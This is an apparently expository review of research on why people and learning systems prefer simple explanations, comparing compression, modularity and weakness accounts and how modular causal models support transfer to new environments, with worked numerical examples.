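The preference for simpler explanations also depends on causal structure. In Liquin and Lombrozo's *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, 544 adults each compared a one-cause explanation with a two-cause explanation. The preference for one cause was strongest when there were two independent effects to explain, as with Treda's symptoms. It was modest when there was a single effect and the two causes had to act together to produce it, like two keys that are both needed to open a safe. When either cause would have been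 enough, people preferred the explanation with both.

Someone might prefer an explanation with an extra cause because it fits what happened better. Suppose either of two leaks would flood a cellar 50% of the time. Two independent leaks would flood it 75% of the time, so together they fit a flood better than one leak does. But if each leak occurs in only one house in ten, a house is ten times less likely to have both than to have a particular one. A homeowner who considers only how well an explanation fits the flood will prefer two leaks, although one is more probable overall.

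Samuel Johnson and colleagues proposed in 2019 that people use two opposing rules of thumb, one for each side of this trade-off. In their experiments, people gave simpler explanations a higher prior probability but gave complex ones a higher *likelihood*, the probability of the evidence if the explanation is true. Liquin and Lombrozo's results fit this proposal. When they told participants that both explanations had the same base rate and the same likelihood, the preference for simplicity weakened and the preference for complexity sometimes reversed.

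### Is simplicity only a clue to probability?

People might prefer simple explanations only because they expect them to be more probable. *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability* (Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, 2022) tested this with two groups of 233 adults, using alien diseases like those Lombrozo used. On a scale from 0 to 100, some participants rated how probable each explanation was, and others rated how satisfying it was. The first group also estimated each explanation's prior and likelihood without any information about frequencies.

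On average, participants gave the single disease a higher prior than the pair (33% versus 23%) and a higher likelihood (81% versus 66%). Johnson and colleagues had found the opposite difference in likelihoods. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo reproduced both results in a further study and traced the disagreement partly to whether the wording suggested that the symptoms occur independently.

These estimates did not fully explain the preference. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo found that the simpler explanation still scored about 27 points higher after they adjusted for the estimates statistically. They then gave the second group numbers for the priors and likelihoods taken from the first group's estimates. The table shows the advantage of the simpler explanation, in points, after adjusting for priors and likelihoods.

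| Rating | Participants estimated the numbers | Researchers supplied the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 27.6 | 13.3 |
| Satisfaction | 27.7 | 23.7 |

Supplying the numbers halved the advantage of simple explanations in probability, which suggests that people rely on simplicity more when probabilities are uncertain or hard to work out. The advantage in satisfaction hardly changed, so people may also like simple explanations for reasons unrelated to probability, such as ease of understanding. The statistical adjustment added the effects of priors and likelihoods, whereas Bayes' theorem multiplies priors by likelihoods. Including the product in the analysis made little difference.

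These results don't fit neatly into a purely Bayesian account. In *From Probability to Consilience*, Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020) split the logarithm of an explanation's probability into a sum of terms. Some terms measure how well the explanation fits each fact and how well it links the facts together. Simplicity enters through the prior, which penalizes complex explanations regardless of the data. Lombrozo's 2007 results have this form. But in Vrantsidis and Lombrozo's second study, simplicity still had an effect after they adjusted for the priors they supplied, which shouldn't happen if it worked only through the prior.

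Wojtowicz and DeDeo apply the same breakdown to conspiracy theories, and suggest that believers may give too much weight to connections between facts and too little to simplicity. A conspiracy theory is simple in one sense, because it connects every visible fact to every other, but it does so by positing an elaborate set of hidden causes.

*Simplicity and Probability in Human Judgment* makes a stronger claim for probability. Brooke-Wilson, Rosenfeld and colleagues modeled Pacer and Lombrozo's key results computationally and concluded that probability alone can explain one form of the simplicity bias. An example shows how this could work for the first experiment. Suppose that Hummel's disease affects one alien in 20 and always causes the diseases below it, and that each of those diseases also arises independently in one alien in 20. In the diamond, the explanation with Hummel's is about 21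 times as probable as the one without it. In the chain, the two explanations are almost equally probable. Someone who cared only about probability would therefore make the same choices as the participants, without counting unexplained causes.

The second experiment is harder to explain this way, because participants saw how common each combination was. However, they saw each group only briefly, and the diamond had more combinations to remember than the chain. People who remembered the frequencies poorly could reasonably rely on what they expected beforehand. It is therefore hard to tell from their choices whether they valued simplicity for its own sake or were using these expectations.

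### Leaving room for hidden causes

People may also choose a simple explanation because they suspect an unseen cause is responsible for the rest. Gong, Valentin and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Paradoxical parsimony* with a model that builds causal rules at random from AND, OR and NOT. Longer rules need more random steps, so the model generates them less often. It then discards every rule that contradicts the observations.

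Suppose a potion turns into medicine when it contains ingredient A alone, but not when it contains B alone, both ingredients or neither. If nothing is hidden and the same ingredients always give the same result, both A and B must matter. But if there is a hidden third ingredient, H, the rule might be "A and H", with H present when A was used alone and absent when A was used with B. If H is present at random half the time, the chance of this is one in four. This rule uses only one visible ingredient, and more hidden ingredients would allow more such rules. The model therefore shifts towards simpler explanations of the visible ingredients as the number of hidden ones grows, especially when the pattern would otherwise need a complicated rule.

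Gong and colleagues showed 90 people 14 such patterns, with zero, one or two hidden ingredients. When at least one ingredient was hidden, people were less likely to say that both visible ingredients mattered and more likely to say that neither did. Their average confidence also fell, from 75 out of 100 with nothing hidden to 68 with one hidden ingredient and 66 with two.

These results match the direction of the model's predictions better than their size. The model's answers differed significantly between one and two hidden ingredients, but people's did not. People's answers changed significantly for only two of the five kinds of pattern. Even with no hidden ingredients, 14% of answers were that neither ingredient mattered, which could not have been true. Some participants may not have understood the rules of the game, or may have used a shortcut instead of considering every possible hidden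 cause.

People's explanations may be simpler than the mechanisms they believe in. For example, someone who says "ingredient A makes the medicine" may think that several other things matter too, but not know what they are.

### How much detail does a cause need?

The experiments described so far gave people a list of possible causes. Outside the laboratory, people must also decide how finely to describe each cause. A model of cancer might record only whether someone smokes, or how many cigarettes they smoke a day. In *Building compressed causal models of the world*, Kinney and Lombrozo treat this choice as a trade-off between compression and information.

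In an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a pigeon pecks at every red target and at nothing else. A model could sort the targets into red and not red, or into scarlet, other reds and not red. Suppose a quarter of the targets are scarlet, a quarter are other reds and half are not red. Recording which of the three categories a target belongs to takes an average of 1.5 bits, but recording only whether it is red takes one bit. Both descriptions predict the pecking perfectly, so combining the reds saves an average of half a bit and loses no useful information.

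If the pigeon pecks only at scarlet, the broader category, "red or not", gives only 0.31 bits of information about whether it will peck, while the three categories give 0.81. But someone who only wants to stop the pigeon pecking, and has a green target to show it, doesn't need the extra half bit, because it is enough to know that the pigeon ignores targets that aren't red.

Kinney and Lombrozo's theory predicts that people will prefer the most compressed model when all else is equal, balance compression against lost information, and accept losing information that doesn't affect their decisions. Kinney and Lombrozo report support for all three predictions in six studies, with 2,364 participants, of how people evaluate, produce and represent causal claims. On this account, the right amount of detail depends on both the world and what someone plans to do with the explanation, so two people with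 the same data could reasonably choose different causes.

### Seeds and flower beds

Averaging a model's fit over its possible parameter values penalises flexible models, as the two coin models showed. In *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making*, a peer-reviewed preprint in eLife, Piasini, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how closely people's choices match that penalty. Each participant saw two shapes and ten red dots on a screen. A computer had chosen one shape at random, chosen a point on it, and scattered the dots around that point. The researchers compared the shapes to flower beds and the dots to seeds from one flower, and asked participants which bed the flower was in.

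Suppose one shape is a single point and the other is a line one unit long, one unit above it. The dots scatter with a standard deviation of one unit, and their centre is halfway between the point and the middle of the line. The middle of the line explains the dots as well as the point does, but the rest of the line explains them less well. Averaged over the whole line, the dots are only 70% as probable as they are under the point. An ideal observer therefore prefers the point by 1.4 to 1, and switches to the line only when the centre of the dots is about 54% of the way up to it.

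Piasini and colleagues divided the ideal observer's penalty into four parts and designed a pair of shapes to test each one. They recruited 202 people, about 50 for each pair, and each person made 500 choices. In the table, zero means a feature had no influence beyond how well the shape fitted the dots, and one means it had as much influence as it would on an ideal observer. The last column comes from a second experiment, in which 201 other people only had to say which shape was closer to the centre of the dots.

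| Penalty | Shape that incurs it | Which bed? | Which is closest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensionality | A line instead of a point | 4.66 | 2.29 |
| Boundary | A line with its tip nearest the dots | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| Volume | A longer line | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Robustness | A curve that bends away from the dots | 2.21 | 2.27 |

People were sensitive to all four features but did not weight them ideally. They penalised the line's extra dimension more than four times as heavily as was ideal and mostly ignored length. Piasini and colleagues suggest that people give more weight to features that are easier to work out. But in their reply to a reviewer, they acknowledge that volume may not be hard to work out in this task, because it depends only on the length of the line.

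The participants probably did not learn the preference during the experiment. Applying the ideal penalties would have given them only about five more correct answers out of 500, and they saw their scores only after every 100 choices. Among participants who compared a point with a line, those whose sensitivity was further from the ideal tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.69).

In the second experiment, the correct answer depended only on distance, so preferring the simpler shape could only cause mistakes. People still preferred it, but they penalised the extra dimension about half as much as before. Piasini and colleagues think people are unsure exactly which point on each shape is closest, so they consider many possible points, which produces the penalty. Random errors in seeing the dots wouldn't explain the preference, because in simulations such errors shifted choices towards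 the more complex shape.

The researchers also trained 50 neural networks on each task. Networks trained to identify where the dots came from developed penalties close to the ideal ones, while those trained to pick the closest shape developed almost none. The second set may still have had another kind of simplicity bias, because the experiment measured how the networks compared shapes, not how complex the functions they learned were.

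A reviewer objected that four pairs of shapes are too few to show how well the results generalize. Piasini and colleagues replied that the boundary and robustness penalties vary with the position of the dots, so the experiment covered more cases than it seems to, but they agreed that a wider range of shapes would be worth testing. The comparison with networks is also uneven, because the networks trained on many examples with the correct answers, while people had instructions, a short practice session and occasional scores. People might have given up the preference too if they had received as much correction as the networks did.

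## Is the preference better explained by modularity or by compression?

Pacer and Lombrozo suggested that a single root cause is a compact way to store information and helps people predict and intervene. Each of these advantages is the basis of a general account of why learners favour simple hypotheses. On the *compression account*, learners favour short descriptions and divide a hypothesis into parts only when that shortens it. On the *modularity account*, learners favour hypotheses made of parts that they can adjust and reuse separately, and such hypotheses tend to look simple.

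### Repairing one part at a time

The modularity account owes much to the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, who in 1962 told a story about two watchmakers. Each makes watches of 1,000 parts, and telephone calls keep interrupting them. If Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the unit he is working on. If each step has a 1% chance of interruption, Hora needs about 1,200 steps per watch on average and Tempus about 2.3 million.

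Simon used the story to explain why complex systems in nature tend to consist of smaller stable ones. He added that if important systems exist without this structure, people may largely fail to notice or understand them. Modular hypotheses might therefore look simple partly because people can understand them one part at a time.

*What program structures enable efficient induction?*, a LessWrong post, applies a similar idea to learning. It starts by treating Solomonoff's method as a search for the shortest program that reproduces the observations. When a new observation contradicts that program, the next shortest may look nothing like it, so the learner has to search again from scratch. Modifying the current program would be more efficient. In a modular program, each part influences only a few others, so a small part must be responsible for any one error, and the learner can change that part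 and leave the rest alone.

Suppose an 80-bit program makes a wrong prediction. Searching every program of that length for a replacement would mean considering 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴, candidates. But if the program consists of eight ten-bit parts and only one is at fault, there are at most 8 × 2¹⁰ = 8,192 replacements to try. A modular program therefore takes less work to correct than an entangled one of the same length, but a preference for short descriptions gives no reason to choose one over the other.

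Compression doesn't automatically produce parts like these. *an introduction to modular induction*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, describes an attempt to make a program discover categories such as "oak tree". The program stores one prototype for each category, plus the details that distinguish each instance, and tries to minimize the total number of bits. If a prototype can be any program, the solution with the fewest bits has a single category whose only member is the whole world, because one large program can share code among everything it describes and splitting it up tends to add code.

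A commenter replies that the large program would still be roughly modular inside, because calling the same function repeatedly saves code. That is plausible, but parts that share a function are not independent. If a program uses one function to predict how both oaks and beeches grow, the program is shorter, but correcting the function for oaks also changes the predictions for beeches. Compression therefore favors sharing code even where separate functions would be easier to repair.

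### Circuits with changing goals

Researchers have simulated evolution to study how a system itself becomes modular, which is a separate question from whether the world or a causal model is modular. In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved logic circuits and small neural networks by repeatedly testing a population, keeping the best and making mutated copies. With a fixed goal, the results were not modular. When they switched the circuits' goal every 20 generations, with each new goal combining the same subtasks in a different way, the circuits became modular, with separate parts for the shared subtasks. The circuits also reached a given level of performance much faster than with a fixed goal.

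*The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012), a review, reports that randomly varying goals did not lead to modularity, and that modularity decreases if goals stop varying.

A fixed goal that divides neatly into subtasks isn't enough to produce modularity either. *Facilitated Variation*, a later study from Alon's group, found non-modular circuits for a fixed goal made of two separate comparisons joined by an "or". *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* describes a circuit that had to output "yes" when x equals y and w equals z. The evolved circuit was not modular. It merged the parts and used 11 NAND gates, which output "no" only when both inputs are "yes", and no smaller circuit can compute the answer. The standard modular design uses 12 gates, five for each comparison and two to combine the results.

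Modular designs are also far rarer than non-modular ones and usually perform worse, as *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* explains. Even a simulation that starts with a modular solution quickly evolves away from it, because so many possible changes connect the modules that one of them almost always improves performance. So random weights can favour simple functions, as they do in many neural networks, without making the networks' internal structure modular.

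John Wentworth's post *Evolution of Modularity* concludes from Kashtan and Alon's experiments that an evolved system's modularity comes to match that of its environment. For example, different bacteria need to pursue or avoid different chemicals, and they have separate components for sensing, processing and movement. By contrast, the ribosome, which builds proteins, has had almost the same job throughout evolution, and most of its pieces have no obvious function of their own. Wentworth presents these as qualitative examples and says he has seen no quantitative evidence that natural goals vary in this modular way. Kashtan and Alon's circuits changed only by mutation and selection, so the experiments don't directly show that individual learners become modular because their environment is.

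### A cost for connections

Modules can also evolve when the goal never changes. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, used a task from Kashtan and Alon's work in which a network must detect whether a pattern on an eight-pixel "retina" contains an object on both the left and the right half. They evolved populations of 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations, with 50 runs for each condition. In one condition, selection depended only on the share of the 256 possible patterns that a network classified correctly. In the other, selection also favoured networks with a low sum of squared connection lengths.

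They scored modularity with a measure called Q, which compares the number of connections inside modules with the number expected in a random network with the same total number of connections. A higher score means a more modular network. The table gives medians or percentages for the two conditions. For the last two rows, the researchers moved networks that had already solved one version of the task to the other, where "and" became "or" or the reverse.

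| | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity (Q) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Patterns classified correctly | 98% | 100% |
| Left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% of runs | 56% of runs |
| Generations to adapt from "and" to "or" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "or" to "and" | 222.5 | 12 |

To find out why the connection cost had this effect, Clune and colleagues searched for good networks at every combination of cost and modularity. They found both modular and non-modular networks that performed perfectly across the range, so selection for performance alone would not favor modular ones. But the perfect networks with the lowest connection costs were modular. Counting connections instead of measuring their length gave similar results, as did shuffling the positions of the inputs.

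Penalizing connections is a simplicity bias by one measure, so this experiment supports the compression account's claim that a preference for simplicity can produce modular structure. It doesn't always do so, because the 11-gate circuit isn't modular even though it has the fewest gates and, since each NAND gate has two inputs, the fewest connections into gates. Whether a simplicity bias produces modules depends on whether merging them would give a simpler solution to the task.

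The connection cost also raised Q on a task with no separate subtasks, in which the network had to detect whether any four pixels were on. The increase was smaller than on the modular task, but it counts against the idea that a system's modularity simply matches its environment's. Part of the increase may reflect sparse wiring rather than useful parts, since networks with low connection costs tended to have higher Q even when Clune and colleagues generated them at random.

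### Which pressure matters more?

Clune and colleagues doubt that changing goals are the main source of modularity in nature. Adaptability helps only in the long run, so selection for it is indirect and may be weak. Nobody knows how many natural environments change in a modular way, or whether they do so often enough. Connections always require material and energy, at least in nervous systems. In the simulations, a penalty on connections with a fixed goal produced about as much modularity as changing goals did at their best, and more than slowly changing goals did. Combining the two produced the most modularity.

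Some evidence from nature supports changing goals as an explanation for modularity. Clune and colleagues cite a 2007 study which found that the modularity of bacteria's metabolic networks is correlated with how often their environments change. But the explanation assumes that the goals are already modular, and *Spontaneous Emergence of Modularity in a Model of Evolving Individuals* (2009) points out that this leaves open how modularity first arose. In its model, modules appear without modular goals when the environment changes and individuals can also transfer genes to one another. Clune and colleagues suggest instead that connection costs could create some initial modularity, which selection for adaptability could then increase.

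Other models suggest that both explanations are incomplete. *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* reports that modular goals produce modules if mutations multiply connection strengths by random numbers, but not if they add random numbers. Multiplying a strength close to zero leaves it close to zero, so the wiring becomes sparse without an explicit penalty on connections. In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, targets alternated as hosts and parasites evolved in response to each other, but modularity did not increase under any combination of settings, or in a version in which only half of the target took part.

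Neither alternating goals nor connection costs are necessary in every simulation, and alternating goals are not sufficient. The simulations can't show which pressure matters more in nature, because that depends on how natural environments change and how large connection costs are in each kind of network.

### When the two accounts agree

The compression and modularity accounts make the same recommendation under one condition. Suppose a causal model has eight mechanisms and each takes 100 bits to describe. A learner describes the first environment with all eight, which takes 800 bits. Ten more environments follow, and in each of them one mechanism changes. Sending the whole model again each time takes 11 × 800 = 8,800 bits in total. Sending only the changed mechanism takes 100 bits plus 3 bits to say which of the eight it is, so the total is

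800 + 10 × 103 = 1,830 bits.

This is about a fifth as long.

| Later environments | Whole model each time | Changed mechanisms only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 800 |
| Ten, each with one change | 8,800 | 1,830 |
| Ten, each with four changes | 8,800 | 4,920 |
| Ten, each with all eight changed | 8,800 | 8,800 |

Keeping mechanisms separate loses its advantage when there is only one environment or when everything changes at once. If merging them would shorten the model from 800 bits to 750, a learner facing a single environment should merge them, as evolution did with the 11-gate circuit.

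The condition is that environments differ in only a few mechanisms at a time. Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues proposed this assumption, the *sparse change of mechanisms*, in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021). It is stronger than the principle that mechanisms carry no information about one another, because eight mechanisms could satisfy that principle and still all change whenever the environment does.

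The saving also requires dividing the model into the right parts. Suppose 90% of people with a disease have a certain symptom, compared with 10% of people without it, and the disease spreads from 1% of the population to 10%. A model can describe the disease first and then the symptom, or the other way round. Both models need three numbers and fit the data equally well.

| Model | Number | Before | After |
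|---|---|---|---|
| Disease → symptom | People with the disease | 1% | 10% |
| | Symptom, given the disease | 90% | 90% |
| | Symptom, given no disease | 10% | 10% |
| Symptom → disease | People with the symptom | 10.8% | 18% |
| | Disease, given the symptom | 8.3% | 50% |
| | Disease, given no symptom | 0.1% | 1.2% |

Only one number changes between the two populations in the causal model, whereas all three change in the reverse model. A learner that compresses each population separately has little reason to prefer either model, but one that compresses both together saves bits by using the causal model.

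Even so, the learner could store its model in merged form, say in 750 bits. A sender could still transmit the instruction "unpack the model into eight mechanisms and replace the third with this one". The unpacking program adds bits only once, so over many environments the total is almost as short as before. But the learner has to do the unpacking, and it may have no practical way to separate the mechanisms. Compression can therefore explain why a modular description of the *changes* is short, but to explain why the learner's own structure should be modular, we also have to consider the work of finding and making each change, which is the subject of the modularity account.

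### An attempt to join the accounts

Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, connect the modularity and compression accounts through the idea that only a few mechanisms change at a time. They argue that brains and artificial neural networks form similar internal representations of images because both have to predict well with limited resources in environments that keep changing.

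They illustrate this with a learner that predicts a yes-or-no answer from two clues. One clue always matches the answer, while the other matches it in one environment and is always wrong in another, and the learner can't see which environment it is in. If it relies on the unstable clue, it needs extra bits every time the environment is not the one it expects, so the excess grows in proportion to the number of cases. If it uses the stable clue, the only extra bits come from learning the rule, and in simple settings they grow with the logarithm of the number of cases.

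The learner could instead add a correction for each environment, but then its description grows with the number of environments. Dittrich and Kinne call this added length an "exception tax". Suppose the rule based on the stable clue takes 600 more bits to describe at the start, while each correction takes 40. The two descriptions are equally long at 15 environments, and beyond that the stable rule is shorter. Marty and colleagues' formula for when a network switches features has the same form, with training examples in place of environments.

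Dittrich and Kinne note that a stable clue need not be a cause. It may come from a quirk of the camera that took all the pictures, or from a hidden common cause that no environment disturbs. They claim that compression leads to causal mechanisms only if the mechanisms can change independently and the learner meets environments that change one or a few of them at a time. They accept that information theory can't show that either condition holds.

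Much of Dittrich and Kinne's conclusion follows from these conditions, for the reason the bit calculation shows. This usefully turns part of the dispute into a factual question about how environments change. But they go too far when they claim that representations that match the mechanisms are the only compression-efficient solution. A merged model with a program for unpacking it can be nearly as short, and their argument rules it out only if unpacking uses too much of the learner's limited resources.

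They also treat the similarity between brains and networks as evidence for their principle, although it might come from shared images and tasks. They suggest testing this alternative by varying the range of training environments while keeping the data and the network's design fixed. If the alternative is right, accuracy in the original environment should be enough to predict how closely a network resembles a brain.

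### Ruling out as little as possible

*The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (Bennett, 2023) argues for a third account, in which a learner should choose the hypothesis that fits the data and rules out the least beyond them, whatever its length or modularity. Bennett's maxim is "Explanations should be no more specific than necessary."

His definition uses a language with a finite vocabulary of basic claims. A statement is a set of claims that can all be true together. The *extension* of a hypothesis h, written Z_h, is the set of all statements in the language that include every claim in h. The *weakness* of h is the number of statements in its extension, |Z_h|, while its description length is the number of claims it contains, |h|. A hypothesis with few claims is often weak, because many statements include them, but a shorter hypothesis can have a smaller extension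 than a longer one.

Bennett gives an example with six possible cases, which we can number 1 to 6. The learner has met situations that could lead to cases 1, 2 or 4, and knows that 1 and 4 are right and 2 is wrong. Two hypotheses fit:

| Hypothesis | Length | Cases it permits | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | 1 | 1, 4 | 2 |
| j and k | 2 | 1, 4, 5, 6 | 4 |

Compression selects z, and weakness selects "j and k". Bennett then assumes that all possible tasks are equally probable. Cases 3, 5 and 6 are new, so there are eight possible sets of further right answers. His proof counts how many of these sets each hypothesis permits. The hypothesis z permits none of the new cases, so it permits only the empty set, or one in eight. "j and k" permits two new cases, so it permits four in eight. In general the proportion is 2^w / 2^u, where u is the number of new cases and w is the number the hypothesis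 permits. The weakest hypothesis has the largest w, so it always does best.

This proof seems flawed because it counts a hypothesis as successful if it permits every right answer, while Bennett's definition of a correct model also requires it to exclude every wrong one. In a task that covers all the new cases, z is then correct only if none of them is right, and "j and k" only if 5 and 6 are right and 3 is wrong. Each is correct for one of the eight possible sets of right answers, so weakness gives no advantage, as we would expect from the no-free-lunch theorems. Weakness could still help in tasks where every situation has a right answer, because a hypothesis that excludes every answer to a new situation is then certain to fail.

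The coin example also supports the opposite view, since the more permissive model's flexibility lowered the probability it gave to balanced sequences. In Bennett's framework, a hypothesis permits or forbids a case without dividing a limited amount of probability among the cases it permits, so flexibility carries no such penalty. Forster and colleagues even preferred causal graphs that imply more independencies because there are more ways to refute them.

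Bennett also compared weakness and description length in experiments on binary arithmetic. Each task had 16 correct eight-bit strings, each with four input bits and four output bits. A program received some of these strings and found both the weakest and the shortest logical formula that fit them. It then used each formula to fill in a missing bit, and a run counted as successful only if the result matched all 16 strings exactly.

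| Operation | Strings seen | Success with weakest | Success with shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 11% | 10% |
| Addition | 10 | 27% | 13% |
| Addition | 14 | 68% | 24% |
| Multiplication | 6 | 5% | 1% |
| Multiplication | 10 | 16% | 8% |
| Multiplication | 14 | 46% | 21% |

The weakest formula's success rate was 110% to 500% of the shortest formula's, which is an improvement of 10% to 400%. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) later overstated this as a "110 - 500% improvement". The largest ratio comes from success rates of 5% and 1%, so a few more or fewer successes would change it a lot. The clearest advantage is with 14 strings, where the weakest formula succeeded more than twice as often on both operations.

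These results show that, in a given language, the shortest formula is not always the best guide. But they cover only two operations on very short strings, and Bennett measured length by counting claims in one vocabulary. A different vocabulary could change both the lengths and the extensions. The experiments also didn't compare modular formulas with entangled ones, so they don't test the modularity account.

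Bennett's 2024 paper explains why simple hypotheses would so often predict well if weakness is what matters. With an unlimited vocabulary, a single word could express any constraint, so every hypothesis could be equally short and length would not distinguish between them. But real vocabularies are finite. Engineers design languages to be useful for many purposes, and natural selection favours adaptable organisms, so both tend to give weak constraints short expressions. Simplicity and good prediction then go together because weakness causes both. Bennett compares this to the link between ambulances and deaths, which both result from serious injuries.

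The point about vocabulary is sound, and resembles Goodman's point about "grue". The claim that selection gives short expressions to weak constraints is more speculative, because Bennett argues for it without testing it. It also depends on the earlier proof that weakness is the best guide.

### Observations that would separate the accounts

Compression and modularity both predict that learners that have met many environments with sparse changes will separate the mechanisms, so testing these learners is a poor way to distinguish the two accounts. The accounts' predictions differ more in other cases.

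| Case | Compression | Modularity | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lasting environment, where the shortest fitting hypothesis is entangled | The entangled hypothesis | A modular one, if it is only slightly longer | Whichever rules out less |
| All mechanisms change together, by a short rule | Fast adaptation | Slow adaptation, because every part needs changing | No clear prediction |
| Two hypotheses of equal length with the same parts, one more permissive | No preference | No preference | The more permissive one |

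The evidence from the evolved circuits on the first case favours compression. Fixed goals led to merged circuits, and modularity declined when changing goals became fixed. But selection in those simulations acted on performance and could not reward a circuit for being easy to change later. An experiment with learners could test the modularity account more fairly by giving them a history of sparse changes and then a long period without change. A learner that favours short descriptions should gradually merge its parts to save bits, while one that favours separate parts should keep them separate.

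For the second case, suppose that every mechanism in the eight-part model doubles in strength. Describing eight new mechanisms takes 800 bits, but "double everything" might take 20. A learner that adapts after a few examples must have found the shared rule, and a preference for small local repairs would not lead it there. The reverse test is to change one known mechanism and record how much of the learner's internal structure changes. Dittrich and Kinne propose such a test and say that their link between compression and causal mechanisms fails if the most efficient predictors have to change throughout.

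Bennett's experiments compared the shortest formula with the weakest, so the two formulas could differ in both length and weakness. A cleaner test would match the formulas for length and structure and vary only how many unseen cases they permit. It would also count any wrong answer a formula permits as an error. Because the proof for weakness assumes that all tasks are equally likely, the test would need to use tasks drawn from real problems as well as from a uniform distribution.

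## How do modular causal models support transfer and composition?

If environments differ in only a few mechanisms at a time, a learner that stores the mechanisms separately should need less data to adapt to a new environment. Researchers call this *transfer*. It should also handle new combinations of familiar mechanisms, which they call *composition*. Small experiments show both benefits, but only when the learner has the right modules, which neural networks often fail to find.

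### Nine numbers or 99

When the disease in the last section's example became more common, one number changed in the model that ran from disease to symptom, and all three changed in the reverse model. *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (Bengio, Deleu and colleagues, 2019) studies the same asymmetry in variables with more values. Suppose A causes B, and each takes ten values. The causal model has a table for P(A) with nine free numbers, since the tenth follows from the other nine, and a table for P(B | A) with nine free numbers in each of its ten rows. The reverse model has tables of the same size for P(B) and P(A | B). Each model therefore has 99 free numbers, and they predict equally well as long as the environment stays the same.

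Now suppose only P(A) changes. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a change in the weather alters how often it rains but not how people use umbrellas in response. The causal model has to relearn only the 9 numbers in P(A). The reverse model has to relearn all 99, because P(B) and P(A | B) both depend on P(A). If a table is still correct, the average gradient on its entries is zero, so gradient descent doesn't systematically change them.

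To test this, Bengio and colleagues fitted both models to a large amount of data from one distribution, changed P(A), and let the models adapt to new examples one at a time. They did this for 100 starting distributions with 100 changes each. The causal model adapted faster, and its lead was largest in the first 10 to 20 examples. With enough data, the two models predicted equally well. Bengio and colleagues therefore proposed using the speed of adaptation to infer which variable is the cause, which can't be determined from tests of independence when there are only two variables.

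The causal model's advantage depends on which mechanism changes. If P(B | A) changes instead, the causal model has to relearn 90 numbers, almost as many as the reverse model's 99. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage would be smaller in this case.

### When the causal model adapts more slowly

Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, found a gap in the counting argument. Guarantees for gradient descent usually depend on how far the parameters have to move, measured by the sum of their squared changes, rather than on how many have to change. They proved that when the distribution of the cause changes, the reverse model has to move at least K times as far as the causal model by this measure, where K is the number of values each variable can take. The original argument's conclusion therefore holds in this case, though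 for a different reason.

When something overrides the effect, either model can have the shorter distance to move. The table applies their measure to the disease and its symptom, with each probability p written as log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). In the last two rows, 10% of people have the disease, and a drug determines how many people show the symptom, regardless of whether they have the disease.

| Change | Distance for disease → symptom | Distance for symptom → disease |
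|---|---|---|
| The disease spreads from 1% to 10% of people | 5.7 | 11.9 |
| The drug leaves 70% of people with the symptom | 11.1 | 15.2 |
| The drug leaves 1% of people with the symptom | 51.9 | 19.1 |

The causal model does badly in the last row because it stores the probability of the symptom twice, once for ill people and once for healthy people, and has to move both numbers to 1%. The reverse model stores the overall frequency of the symptom once. It also has to remove the link between symptom and disease, but the size of that change doesn't depend on the frequency the drug sets. If the cause has K values, the causal model has to learn the effect's new distribution K times.

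Le Priol and colleagues confirmed this in experiments with variables that took 20 values. The causal model adapted faster when the cause changed, but the reverse model adapted faster when the effect changed. The causal model's advantage was larger, so it did better over an equal mix of both changes. However, the method used to generate the distributions tends to make the effect's values more evenly spread than the cause's. When the researchers treated the two variables symmetrically, the causal model had only a slight advantage after changes to the cause, and neither model had a consistent advantage after changes to the effect.

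*On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (2022), a later study of the same question, reports that causal models adapted only slightly faster than other structured models, but their updates were concentrated in the modules the intervention had changed. Separate mechanisms may therefore do more to protect what a learner already knows than to speed up new learning.

### 125 environments from 15 pieces

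Modular models can reduce how much a learner has to learn, because the same modules can be combined in many ways. In *Modularity in Deep Learning*, Sun and Guyon (2023) describe a factory that buys raw material, forges it into parts and assembles the parts into a product. If the factory can choose among five metals, five presses and five ways to assemble the parts, it has 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 possible production lines. A learner that treats each line as a separate environment has 125 things to learn, while one that models each stage separately has 15. With ten stages of five variants each, the numbers would be about 9.8 million and 50.

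The learner has to identify the parts correctly, and how much data this takes depends on what it can observe. If it can inspect the output of every stage, five production lines can be enough, because each can use a new metal, a new press and a new method of assembly. Now suppose it sees only a quality score for the finished product, which adds up one contribution from each stage. If the first metal always went through the first press, the learner can't tell which of them caused a low score. It needs at least 13 different lines to predict the rest. (There are 15 contributions, but adding a point to every metal and subtracting one from every press leaves all the scores unchanged, and the same is true of metals and methods of assembly, so only 13 numbers matter.)

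Training also has to cover every variant, because a learner that has never seen a particular press at work can't work out what it does just by recombining parts it knows. If the lines are a random sample, the first 15 lines include all 15 variants only 57% of the time, and the first 25 include them all 94% of the time.

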